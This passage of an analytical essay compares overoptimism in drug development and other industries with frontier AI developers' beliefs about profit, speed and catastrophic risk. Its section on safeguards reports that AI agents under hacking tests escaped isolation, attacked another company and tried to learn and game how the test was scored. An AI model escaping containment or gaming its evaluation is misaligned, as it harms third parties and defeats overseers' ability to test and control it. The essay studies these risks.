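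According to Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, 47 percent of drug programmes passed Phase I between 2014 and 2023, 28 percent passed Phase II, 55 percent passed Phase III, and 92 percent of applications to regulators succeeded. Multiplied together, these rates give a programme entering Phase I a 6.7 percent chance of reaching the market. The data cover 10,954 programmes, each one drug for one disease, so a drug for three diseases counts three times. According to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*, the overall rate was 10.4 percent in 2014. The health-data company IQVIA (2026) described success rates as holding steady.

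A 93 percent failure rate doesn't show that drug companies are too optimistic. At the costs and success rates above, which come from different decades, a company would spend about $560 million on trials for every approval, and only $125 million of that would go to the drug that succeeded. If an approved drug earns enough to cover the whole amount, testing the others is a sensible gamble.

"Success" in these figures also means that the company decided to continue, so a company that advanced every drug would have a perfect record in Phase I. The Phase I success rate has fallen from over 75 percent in 2006–2008 to below 40 percent. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* attributes part of the fall to companies looking for early signs that a drug works and stopping sooner when they find none. Stricter selection in Phase I should have raised success rates in later phases,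 but those fell too, perhaps because companies have moved to diseases that are harder to treat.

For the same reason, a high Phase I success rate is weak evidence that the drugs are good. IQVIA found that 75 percent of programmes that used AI at emerging companies passed Phase I in the latest three-year period. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives AI-discovered molecules a Phase I success rate of almost 90 percent but a Phase II rate of about 40 percent, which is no better than the historical average it uses.

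### Why good results in small trials don't last

In *Selection bias, investment decisions and treatment effect distributions*, Wiklund and Burman present a hypothetical example they devised during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospitals test 200 existing drugs against a new disease that kills 20 percent of patients under standard care. Of these drugs, 150 do nothing, and the other 50 save lives to varying degrees. Each trial gives the drug to 50 patients and standard care to another 50. A drug moves to Phase III if it passes a fairly lenient statistical test.

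About nine of the useful drugs pass, but so do about nine of the useless ones, because there are three times as many useless drugs. Half of the drugs that enter Phase III therefore don't work.

The useful drugs that pass also look better than they are. A drug that really reduces the death rate to 15 percent usually fails the test, because the improvement is hard to detect among 50 patients. It passes when unusually few of its patients die by chance, so the death rate in the trials it passes averages only 10 percent. Across all drugs that pass, useful or not, Phase II trials understate the death rate by an average of 6.1 percentage points.

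This is purely selection on error, because the estimates come from counting deaths and the decision to continue follows a fixed rule.

Larger trials reduce the problem. In a more general calculation, Wiklund and Burman set the average effect of all candidate drugs at 1 and let companies advance those with a statistically significant result. These are the figures for one plausible pattern of drug effects:

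| Patients in each group | Share of drugs that pass | Average true effect of those that pass | Their average effect in Phase II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% | 1.42 | 2.52 |
| 50 | 39% | 1.33 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 57% | 1.24 | 1.44 |
| 200 | 75% | 1.14 | 1.22 |

The drugs that pass are better than average in every row, so the trials help companies choose. But trials with 20 patients in each group make those drugs look 77 percent more effective than they are, compared with 7 percent for trials with 200 in each group.

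A company can correct for this by shrinking the estimate toward the average for similar drugs, as an oil company can with its tracts. As a rule of thumb, Wiklund and Burman suggest dividing the estimate's variance by the average effect of such drugs and subtracting the result from the estimate. In the smallest trials above, this would lower the average estimate from 2.52 to 1.62, removing most of the error. They warn that a wrong assumption about how drug effects vary can make the correction too large, or even make the estimate worse.

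Actual trials show the same kind of decline. The rheumatologist Andreas Kerschbaumer compared 44 Phase II trials of rheumatoid arthritis drugs with Phase III trials of the same drugs, MDedge News reported. The Phase II trials overstated the drugs' efficacy by an average of 39 percent on the most lenient of three standard measures of improvement, and by 34 and 39 percent on the other two.

The decline varies in size. In cancer, some comparisons find a clear drop between the two phases, while others find almost none on average. Phase III trials may also enrol different kinds of patients, so any difference may not be due to selection alone.

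### What researchers expected

Before starting a Phase III trial, researchers have to state how much benefit they expect from the drug, because this determines how many patients they need. The expected benefit is the closest thing in drug development to an oil company's bid.

Gan, You and colleagues (2012), in *Assumptions of expected benefits in randomized phase III trials*, compared expected and observed benefits in 235 cancer trials. According to an editorial by Amiri-Kordestani and Fojo (2012), *Why do phase III clinical trials in oncology fail so often?*, the benefit was not statistically significant in 62 percent of the trials, and it was nearly always smaller than the researchers had predicted. The editorial quotes Gan and colleagues' conclusion that researchers "consistently make overly-optimistic assumptions".

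Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2011), in *Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results*, studied 359 trials run by research groups of America's National Cancer Institute, with 150,232 patients in total. Only 17 percent of the trials found the effect the researchers had expected. The researchers overestimated the effect, and by more in inconclusive trials. The median ratio of expected to observed effect (1 would be a correct forecast) was 1.34 in conclusive trials and 1.86 in inconclusive ones.

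Researchers who overestimate a drug's benefit plan trials too small to detect the real benefit reliably, so an effective drug can fail. Suppose they plan a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit they expect. If the true benefit is two thirds as large, the chance falls to 46 percent, and if it is half as large, to 29 percent.

However, the difference between 1.34 and 1.86 overstates how much optimism contributes to inconclusive results. Even if researchers expected the same true benefit in every trial, some trials would find a smaller one by chance. Those trials would be more likely to be inconclusive, and their forecasts would look more exaggerated. The ratio was above 1 in both groups, which is better evidence of overestimation.

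Djulbegovic and colleagues call this overestimation "optimism bias", but it could also come from taking Phase II results at face value. Companies and research groups mostly continue with drugs that did well in Phase II, so a researcher who planned Phase III around the Phase II figure would usually be disappointed. The overestimation would then come from selecting drugs whose Phase II results were too high partly because of error, rather than from the researchers' temperament.

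Researchers also have a practical reason to state a high expected benefit. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected benefit, so doubling the stated benefit cuts the number required to a quarter. Researchers who can afford only 200 patients may state whatever benefit makes 200 sufficient. This resembles strategic misrepresentation, although it may mislead nobody if everyone involved knows how researchers choose the figure.

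Wiklund and Burman's data partly separate these explanations. In most of the 1,077 company-sponsored Phase II trials they examined, the drug had a smaller effect than its developers had planned for. Lucky Phase II results can't explain this, because the companies made their plans before they had those results, but lucky results in animals or in Phase I could. The evidence is rough, since Wiklund and Burman had to estimate what the developers had expected, and many trials in the database reported no usable results.

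Gan and colleagues recommend more realistic expectations and more interim analyses, in which researchers examine the results while the trial is still running. They can then spot a disappointing drug early, whatever the reason for the high forecast.

### Companies with only one drug

The most often cited finding on who advances weak drugs comes from Guedj and Scharfstein, who followed 235 cancer drugs that entered Phase I between 1990 and 2002, all developed by publicly traded companies. They divided the companies into "mature" companies and "early stage" companies that had not yet brought a drug to market. They did not have drug sales for each company, so they counted a company as early stage if its revenue was below $30 million a year. They then split the early-stage companies by whether each company had at least $30 million in cash.

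| | Mature | Early stage, less cash | Early stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Advanced to Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, advanced to Phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

Early-stage companies advanced more of their drugs to Phase II than mature companies did, and those drugs then did worse. On average, tumours shrank in 12 percent of patients in mature companies' Phase II trials, 6 percent in early-stage companies' trials, and 4 percent in trials run by early-stage companies with more cash. Among drugs that reached Phase II within two years, the FDA eventually approved 29 percent of those from mature companies and 8.5 percent of those from early-stage companies.

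The companies with more cash account for much of the pattern, but they had only 31 drugs in Phase II. In a simple comparison of trials that began within two years, the difference in tumour shrinkage between mature and early-stage companies as a whole was not statistically significant. For companies with more cash, the difference was significant after Guedj and Scharfstein allowed for other differences between the drugs.

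They explain the pattern by what managers stand to lose. Suppose a Phase II trial costs $24 million, and a good result would make an otherwise worthless drug worth $300 million. Shareholders should want the trial whenever its chance of success is above 8 percent. But stopping may close the company, or make its managers' knowledge of the drug useless. If avoiding that is worth $12 million to the managers, they will go ahead at any chance above 4 percent. Managers and shareholders can therefore disagree about whether to run the trial even when they agree about its odds.

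At a mature company, senior managers choose among many drugs and have less reason to protect any one of them. Cash matters because a company with plenty of it can fund a Phase II trial itself, while an early-stage company that can't afford the trial has to persuade investors to pay for it, and they may refuse if the drug looks weak.

Guedj and Scharfstein found no sign that the early-stage companies were instead taking sensible gambles on drugs that would earn more if they succeeded. The companies' drugs were about as novel as those of mature companies, and allowing for the size of the market made no difference. The few that reached the market sold less, averaging $13 million in their first year compared with $100 million for mature companies' drugs, though mature companies' larger sales forces could explain some of that gap.

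Optimism is harder to rule out. A manager who sincerely believed a 4 percent chance was 8 percent would also go ahead, and would also find it easier with cash in the bank. Guedj and Scharfstein acknowledge that the managers' private benefit in their model could represent overoptimism. They prefer the incentive explanation, but they had no record of what the managers believed. The contrast with mature companies doesn't settle the question either, because senior managers there have seen many drugs fail, which might make them more realistic as well as less attached.

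### Weaker drugs or weaker standards

Neither attachment nor optimism explains all the figures in the table. If the two kinds of company had started with equally good drugs, the early-stage companies would have advanced the promising ones, as the mature companies did, plus some weaker ones, so at least as large a share of their Phase I drugs should have reached Phase III. But only 8 of their 96 drugs (8 percent) did within these time limits, compared with 22 of 139 (16 percent) for mature companies. The early-stage companies' drugs were probably worse to begin with, although the numbers are small and some of these companies may have lacked the money for Phase III.

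Arora, Gambardella and colleagues (2009), in *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, tried to separate a company's standards from the quality of its drugs. They studied more than 3,000 projects that began between 1980 and 1994, and followed them until 2005. In their model, a company starts trials on humans if

chance of approval > cost of the trials / value of an approved drug.

If trials cost $100 million and an approved drug would be worth $500 million, a company should test any drug with more than a 20 percent chance of approval. A rival whose sales force would make the same drug worth $1 billion should test it if the chance is above 10 percent. A larger share of the rival's drugs will fail in trials, even if its scientists are just as good. Arora and colleagues modelled both the decision to start trials and the result, so they could estimate how good each type of company was at developing drugs separately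 from how selective it was.

After this correction, established drug companies still did better than new biotechnology companies, even allowing for the scale and range of their research. Older biotechnology companies resembled the established ones in both their choices and their performance. This supports the suspicion that Guedj and Scharfstein's early-stage companies had weaker drugs as well as weaker standards. But Arora and colleagues modelled the decision to begin human trials, so their results don't show whether managers later cling to a drug that did poorly in Phase I, which is the decision Guedj and Scharfstein examined.

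Their results can't show whether new companies are optimistic, because the model assumes that every company's estimate of its chances is right on average. If a company habitually overrated its drugs, it would start trials on drugs with poor chances, and this would appear in the model as a low standard or poor ability. Older biotechnology companies may resemble established ones because they improve with experience, because they have more than one drug by then, or because the worst of them have closed.

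### When to keep going

*Progression-seeking bias and rational optimism in research and development* (Lendrem, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "progression-seeking bias" for an urge to keep projects going. This bias can be hard to tell from a reasonable decision to continue. A company can gain by trying a long shot if it stops when the results are bad, just as a founder can if she is able to go back to her old job.

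Suppose a drug has a 15 percent chance of passing a Phase II trial that costs $24 million. If it passes, a $100 million Phase III trial has a 50 percent chance of leading to approval, which is worth $800 million. The drug will fail more than 92 percent of the time, but starting Phase II still gains the company $21 million on average. However, if the managers would go on to Phase III regardless of the Phase II result, the company would lose $64 million on average and should not start Phase II.

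Companies could therefore do better by making it easier to stop developing a drug. In Vivo suggests treating a well-judged early stop as an achievement, as companies already treat an approval. This would help whether managers continue because they are too hopeful or because they fear for their jobs, as long as they don't lose their jobs for stopping.

Some large companies claim success with broader reforms. IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* cites Pfizer and AstraZeneca as evidence that concentrating on fewer areas and overseeing research more firmly can triple success rates. IQVIA sells services to drug companies. A higher success rate can also come from choosing easier diseases. Drugs entering Phase I for blood disorders have a 19.1 percent chance of approval, compared with 4.5 percent for respiratory drugs. A company that switched from respiratory drugs to drugs for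 blood disorders could expect to quadruple its success rate without getting any better at judging drugs. The number of useful drugs approved per dollar spent would be a fairer measure.

### What the regulator changes

A drug company can't sell a drug just because it is certain the drug works. The regulator normally requires Phase III trials to confirm the earlier results, and a lucky result in Phase II doesn't improve a drug's chances in Phase III. In the example of 200 drugs, about nine useless ones entered Phase III. If each has a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck, which is a common standard, there is an 80 percent chance that none will pass.

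The developer usually pays for the extra test. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the average cost of taking a cancer drug through all three trial phases at $671 million, including the cost of failures and of tying up the money. When a company overrates a drug, most of the financial loss therefore falls on the company and its investors, whereas in many public projects it falls on taxpayers.

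Patients in the trials can be harmed too. They risk side effects from drugs that often turn out not to work, and some give up time they could have spent on another treatment. But their number is limited, they have agreed to take part, and doctors are watching for harm.

The regulator also does nothing for drugs that companies underrate. In the same example, 41 of the 50 useful drugs failed the Phase II test, and a company that abandons a drug never learns whether it would have worked. A stricter Phase II standard would send fewer useless drugs into Phase III, but companies would also abandon more of the useful ones.

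Approved drugs may still be somewhat overrated, because passing Phase III requires a good result, which can be partly luck. This error should be much smaller than in Phase II because the trials are larger. Rare side effects are a bigger problem, because Phase III trials can miss them. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26 percent chance of including at least one such case, and doctors could easily attribute a single case to something else.

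## What is known about the beliefs and forecasts of frontier AI developers

Outsiders have to piece together what frontier AI developers believe from interviews, open letters, surveys and resignation posts. There is no record like the one for large drug trials, where researchers write down how much benefit they expect before the trial and anyone can later compare that figure with the result.

An "optimistic" developer may expect to make a lot of money, expect AI to improve quickly, or expect it to be safe. Someone can be optimistic in one of these senses and not in another. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. One guest, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, considered the catastrophic risks overstated and manageable, partly because he expected development to be gradual. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic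 in September 2026, is afraid of superhuman systems because he expects them soon.

### Money

Checking a revenue forecast requires audited accounts for the same period, because other figures can mislead. Fast-growing companies often quote annualized revenue, typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a company forecasts $20 billion for the year and its monthly revenue rises steadily from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December, its annualized revenue in December is $24 billion. That seems to beat the forecast, but the company took in only $18 billion over the year. Even a company that beats its revenue forecast may have been too optimistic about profit, if computers and staff cost more than it planned.

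Companies also have a reason to make their forecasts attractive. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, quote a start-up founder who says that frontier developers need to raise another $20 billion every year, and who thinks the key to this is managing investors' expectations and showing revenue growth. A forecast written for investors is therefore an unreliable guide to what a company privately believes, as is a metro budget written by a city that wants the project.

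A company that buys computers now for products it will sell later should expect to lose money first, so heavy losses don't show that it was too optimistic. A few good years wouldn't show that it was right, either, because frontier developers depend on the same demand for AI, much as the oil companies of 1980 depended on the same oil price. Their results are therefore not independent tests of their judgement.

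Surveys of AI researchers don't fill this gap, because they mostly cover capabilities and harm. To show that companies with more optimistic commercial forecasts were more likely to enter, someone would need to compare what the developers expected to earn with what other companies expected when they considered the same opportunity and declined it.

### Speed

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys experts about AI. Its median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In this direct comparison, the developers are more optimistic about the speed of progress.

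But the experts have underestimated the speed of AI progress at least once. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Results since then suggest that these forecasts were substantially too low.

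The wider research community has also kept moving its forecasts earlier. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers four times about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, the median researcher gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

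Nobody knows yet whether the 2042 forecast is right, and forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the 2024 answer was 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey are unsure why the two answers are so far apart.

If outsiders expect too little progress, a developer with accurate expectations will look like an optimist. But the outsiders' mistake doesn't prove the developer right. For example, if a panel of outsiders expects a score of 14 percent, a company head expects 80 percent, and the result is 45 percent, both are wrong by roughly the same amount.

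Many of the developers' own predictions are too vague to check. Field and colleagues report that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described a priority to "automate scientific discovery". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a collection of mathematical manuscripts under the title "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". The collection is a step towards Pachocki's priority, but he gave no date or threshold, so the prediction can't be scored as right or wrong.

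Some people close to the work say that progress has been faster than they expected. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier developers, includes a comment from Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade. She says the speed of progress has repeatedly surprised her in recent years, "no matter how often I update my predictions". People who habitually expected too much would instead be disappointed.

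Field and colleagues compared company staff with academics more directly. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers about whether AI might soon do AI research and so speed up its own development. Seven worked for frontier developers, four had previously done so, and nine were academics. The academics were more sceptical that progress would become explosive.

The group is small and was not randomly selected. Of 182 people invited, 25 took part. The interviewers found ten of them through recommendations and professional contacts, and many of the others had published or presented work on self-improving AI.

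Company staff may also know more than outsiders. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected developers to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for use inside companies or governments. If they are right, staff are like an oil company that has already drilled next door, and outsiders could not tell their better information from optimism.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so expecting rapid progress did not mean expecting it to go well.

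### What AI researchers say about extreme harm

The largest body of evidence on safety beliefs also comes from AI Impacts. Its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about one in ten replied.

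The survey asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18 percent, up from 5 percent and 16 percent in 2023. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent at least a 25 percent chance.

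These answers are limited evidence of what frontier developers in particular believe. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks company researchers are probably under-represented in its survey, because frontier companies publish less and less at the venues from which it drew its list. The answers also cover extinction and disempowerment together, so the median of 10 percent isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction alone.

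Survey answers depend on how the question is worded and who is recruited. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that 38 to 51 percent of respondents to the 2023 edition, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on these risks was asked nearly the same question. Before the event, their mean answer was about 50 percent and their median was between 40 and 60 percent. Most of the difference from the survey probably comes from who chose to attend, although the wording and date also differed slightly.

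Other surveys count much smaller harms as disasters. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks. The experts judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophe on current trends, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The survey counted a million deaths, or a loss of more than $100 billion, as a catastrophe, so these figures can't be compared with estimates of the chance of extinction. They also can't be added up across risks, because the risks overlap.

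People can also expect a good outcome overall and still see serious danger. In October 2026, the technology publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 64 percent thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. More than a tenth must therefore have held both views.

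### Company staff and everyone else

People who choose to work on AI seem to think better of it than the public does. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Portfolio cites, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. The gap could arise because hopeful people join the field, or because working in it makes people hopeful or better informed. The survey also compares experts with the public, but the relevant comparison is between people who build frontier systems and people who could but don't.

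*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives a little more direct evidence about developers because it separates industry professionals from academics and safety researchers. The safety researchers mostly favoured building human-level AI "eventually, but not soon", and people in industry were more divided. Although 111 people took part, the published percentages match 86 answers, which would put only 14 people in industry. About five of those wanted rapid development, if the paper's figure of 36 is a percentage. The industry group may also include people who don't work for frontier developers, and people may want AI soon without believing it is safe.

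In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns of a "real risk" that AI capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. The signatures show that many employees see this risk, but they can't be used to estimate what share do, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign.

Some individuals have given figures. These are hard to line up with each other:

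| Person | Estimate | What it refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization; no date | If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race* |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | If Anyone Builds It |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Extinction within ten years | L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) |
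| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction; no date | SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction; no date | SMARTmania |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, as reported | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |

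The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period his forecast covers by about six years. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Hubinger also said the risk from present models is low, so his figure depends on how he expects future models to turn out.

Nanda and Irving gave their estimates in a series of filmed interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania, the organisers call the sample unrepresentative because they approached people they knew, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety team members are over-represented.

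The people who resigned are the closest thing to a group that could build frontier AI and chose not to. If optimism about safety kept people in the job, those who stayed should give lower risk estimates than those who left. The table doesn't clearly show this, since Irving has left both companies but Williams, who gave the highest estimate, was still at OpenAI. Six hand-picked people can't settle the question, and an employee's decision to stay differs from a company's decision to build.

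Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks the two companies differ. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI have not "deeply internalized" what is at stake. He says people at Anthropic understand it well but are locked in a race. If he is right, ignorance of the danger can't fully explain why companies go ahead.

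### Company heads who expect danger

The figures from Amodei and Legg are the main evidence against simple optimist selection. If frontier AI companies were those whose leaders thought the technology safest, those leaders should give lower risk estimates than other people do. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent starts at the median researcher's answer and includes the mean. He and the researchers answered different questions, so this doesn't show that he is more worried than the average researcher, but he isn't obviously less worried.

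Others have said similar things without giving numbers. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Elon Musk called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons before he started an AI company. In 2025, he said that AI would happen whether or not he took part, and that he would "rather be a participant."

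A person can name a high risk and still go ahead without misjudging anything. Let p be the chance of catastrophe, B the value of success and L the loss if it goes wrong. Building is worthwhile on average if

(1 − p)B > pL, so p < B / (B + L).

Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be as bad as success would be good should build at any risk below 50 percent, while someone who thinks it would be ten times as bad should build only below 9 percent. If both put the risk at 20 percent, only the first would build, because their values differ even though their forecasts agree. These thresholds also depend on whose gains and losses B and L include, as in any gamble that puts bystanders at risk.

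It is also unclear whether company heads mean what they say. Coxon claims that executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If so, the risk estimates they give in public are too low. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by the AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests instead that some executives never really absorbed what their talk of the end of the world meant, and that such talk sounded visionary and attracted funding. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites listeners to be suspicious of her own statements, since an AI company pays her. Megaproject promoters have an obvious reason to understate costs, but an AI executive may gain from sounding either calm or alarmed, so it is hard to know whether to adjust their risk estimates up or down.

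### What happened to the safeguards

Beliefs about safety can sometimes be tested against events. A company that runs a dangerous test in an isolated environment presumably expects its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to stay there. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They mainly tried to find out how the test was scored and how to game it.

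The isolation failed, and the failure involved hundreds of agents at once. That is good evidence that OpenAI overrated this safeguard, but weaker evidence that the company is too optimistic about safeguards in general. A company that gave each test a one in 1,000 chance of an escape and ran 10,000 tests would expect ten escapes. To judge OpenAI's forecast, an outsider would need to know the odds it gave beforehand and the number of tests without an escape, which news coverage rarely includes.

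There is also no comparison with rivals, so an incident at OpenAI does not show whether a more cautious organisation would have foreseen it, or whether everyone in the field trusted the same kind of isolation. If everyone did, this would be a shared error, and choosing a different developer would not have avoided it.

### Better than the rivals

A company head may be realistic about the danger of AI and still overrate her own company. She may think that AI is very dangerous when other people control it and somewhat less dangerous when she does.

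Suppose five companies are racing to build the first superhuman system, and each has an equal chance of winning. Each head puts the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent if her company wins and at 25 percent if any other does. Her estimate of the overall risk is

0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 25% = 23%.

Now suppose the risk is really 23 percent whichever company wins. All five heads are then exactly right about the overall risk, and their figure is more than twice the median researcher's. But each underestimates by 8 percentage points the risk if her own company wins, and a survey that asked only about overall risk would miss this error. The error keeps her in the race, because she thinks the risk would rise to 25 percent if she quit. It would actually stay at 23 percent, or fall if having fewer competitors made the remaining companies more careful.

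Some insiders reason this way about their own contribution. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. He may well be right that it does, and an employee who works on safety has a better claim than most, but people at every company can say the same.

*If Anyone Builds It* makes the most explicit case for selection. It argues that people who overestimate their chances are more likely to attempt a hard problem, and that company heads tend to be attached to some grand idea of why safety won't give them much trouble. It says that some people in 2015 thought the problem might be as hard as launching rockets, and that "None of them founded OpenAI." But it also quotes Altman's warning from the same period, so worry alone can't have distinguished the founders from those people. The difference would have to be in how solvable the two groups thought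 the problem was.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they spoke to many of the company leaders before those leaders started their companies. Records of such conversations would be valuable because they would show what the leaders believed before entry, but this account is the recollection of two people who want to stop the companies. Their other evidence is a list of scientists and inventors who harmed themselves, such as a rocket pioneer whose engine exploded. The list leaves out careful scientists and inventors who did not harm themselves.

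The laboratory experiments don't clearly support the claim either. Entrants overrated their lead in easy contests but not in hard ones. This suggests that company heads would overrate themselves against their rivals if they see safety as easy, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe many do, but gives little reason to expect it if they see safety as hard. Company heads might also overrate themselves through reference group neglect, if they forget that their rivals joined the race with the same confidence.

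A researcher could measure this fairly simply by asking the head of each company for the chance of catastrophe if their own company were first, and if each of the others were. The true gap between a company's risk and the average of its rivals' must average zero across all the companies. If the heads rated their own companies ten percentage points safer than their rivals on average, they would be overrating themselves by ten points as a group, even if nobody knew the true risks. None of these surveys asked company heads that question or compared their answers with those of people who had the money and skill to build frontier AI but decided against it.

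## Which conditions found in other industries hold in frontier AI

There is no direct evidence on whether company heads overrate themselves, so the best available guide is a comparison of frontier AI with industries that researchers have studied. The table covers developers' judgements about catastrophic harm, not about profit.

| | Oil leases | Start-ups | Megaprojects | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
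| Independent deciders | About three bidders per tract | Anyone with some savings | A promoter and a funder | One company per drug | A handful of companies |
| Private error | Large | Large | Around 30% for costs | Large after small trials | Unknown |
| Shared information | Seismic surveys, price forecasts | Visible record of past ventures | Standard forecasting methods | Published science | Similar methods and safety tests |
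| Feedback | Rival bids at once, output after years | Clear within a few years | Clear once the project is finished | Clear after each trial | Quick on incidents, none on catastrophe |
| Repeated trials | Hundreds of tracts | Few per founder | Few per promoter | Many at large companies | Many models, no catastrophe |
| Who bears the loss | The company | Founder and investors | Mostly taxpayers | Mostly the company | The public as well as investors |
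| Can an outsider stop it? | Rarely | Investors can refuse money | The funder can, but seldom does | The regulator can | Rarely |

Commercially, a frontier developer is more like a large start-up. It gets sales figures every month, and its investors bear most of the loss if it buys too many computers. Studies of founders therefore offer some evidence on whether developers overestimate their profits, but only weak evidence on whether they overestimate the safety of their systems.

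On safety, frontier AI resembles an oil auction in that a few companies decide, and a metro project in that outsiders bear much of the loss. Oil companies could check their estimates against hundreds of tracts, and metro planners can look up what other metros cost, but AI companies have no comparable record for judging safety.

### Five developers and one risky system

Suppose five developers have each trained a similar system, and releasing any of these systems would do more harm than good. The net harm equals one standard deviation of the errors in the developers' estimates. Each developer releases its system if it thinks the benefits outweigh the harm, so each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly releasing it. The table compares independent errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.75, which might happen if all five relied mostly on the same safety tests.

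| Number of developers who release | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 67% |
| Exactly one | 40% | 12% |
| Two to four | 18% | 16% |
| All five | 0.01% | 4% |

An average of 0.8 of the five developers go ahead in both cases, but sharing makes them more likely to be wrong at the same time. The chance that only one is wrong falls by more than two-thirds, while the chance that all five are wrong rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 23.

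Whether this is an improvement depends on how the harm happens. If one release is enough to do all the damage, shared errors help, because the chance of at least one release falls from 58 to 33 percent. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects carefully built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Shared errors remove that defence, because when all five developers make the same mistake, nobody has a carefully built system.

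Shared errors also weaken the usual safeguards. A majority of the five would vote for the harmful release 3 percent of the time if their errors were independent, and 13 percent if their errors were mostly shared.

Nobody has measured how far developers' errors overlap, so the figure of 0.75 is only an illustration. There are signs that the overlap is large. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warned against treating the escape of OpenAI's agents in July as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

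The example also assumes that each developer ignores what it might learn from its rivals' restraint. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that rational parties would take that information into account.

### Reasons to expect the same problem in AI

In drug development, a regulator can stop a company that overrates its product. Frontier AI developers face fewer such vetoes, at least in the United States. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). An auditor who monitors a model's safety can embarrass a company, but that doesn't give the auditor the power to stop a release.

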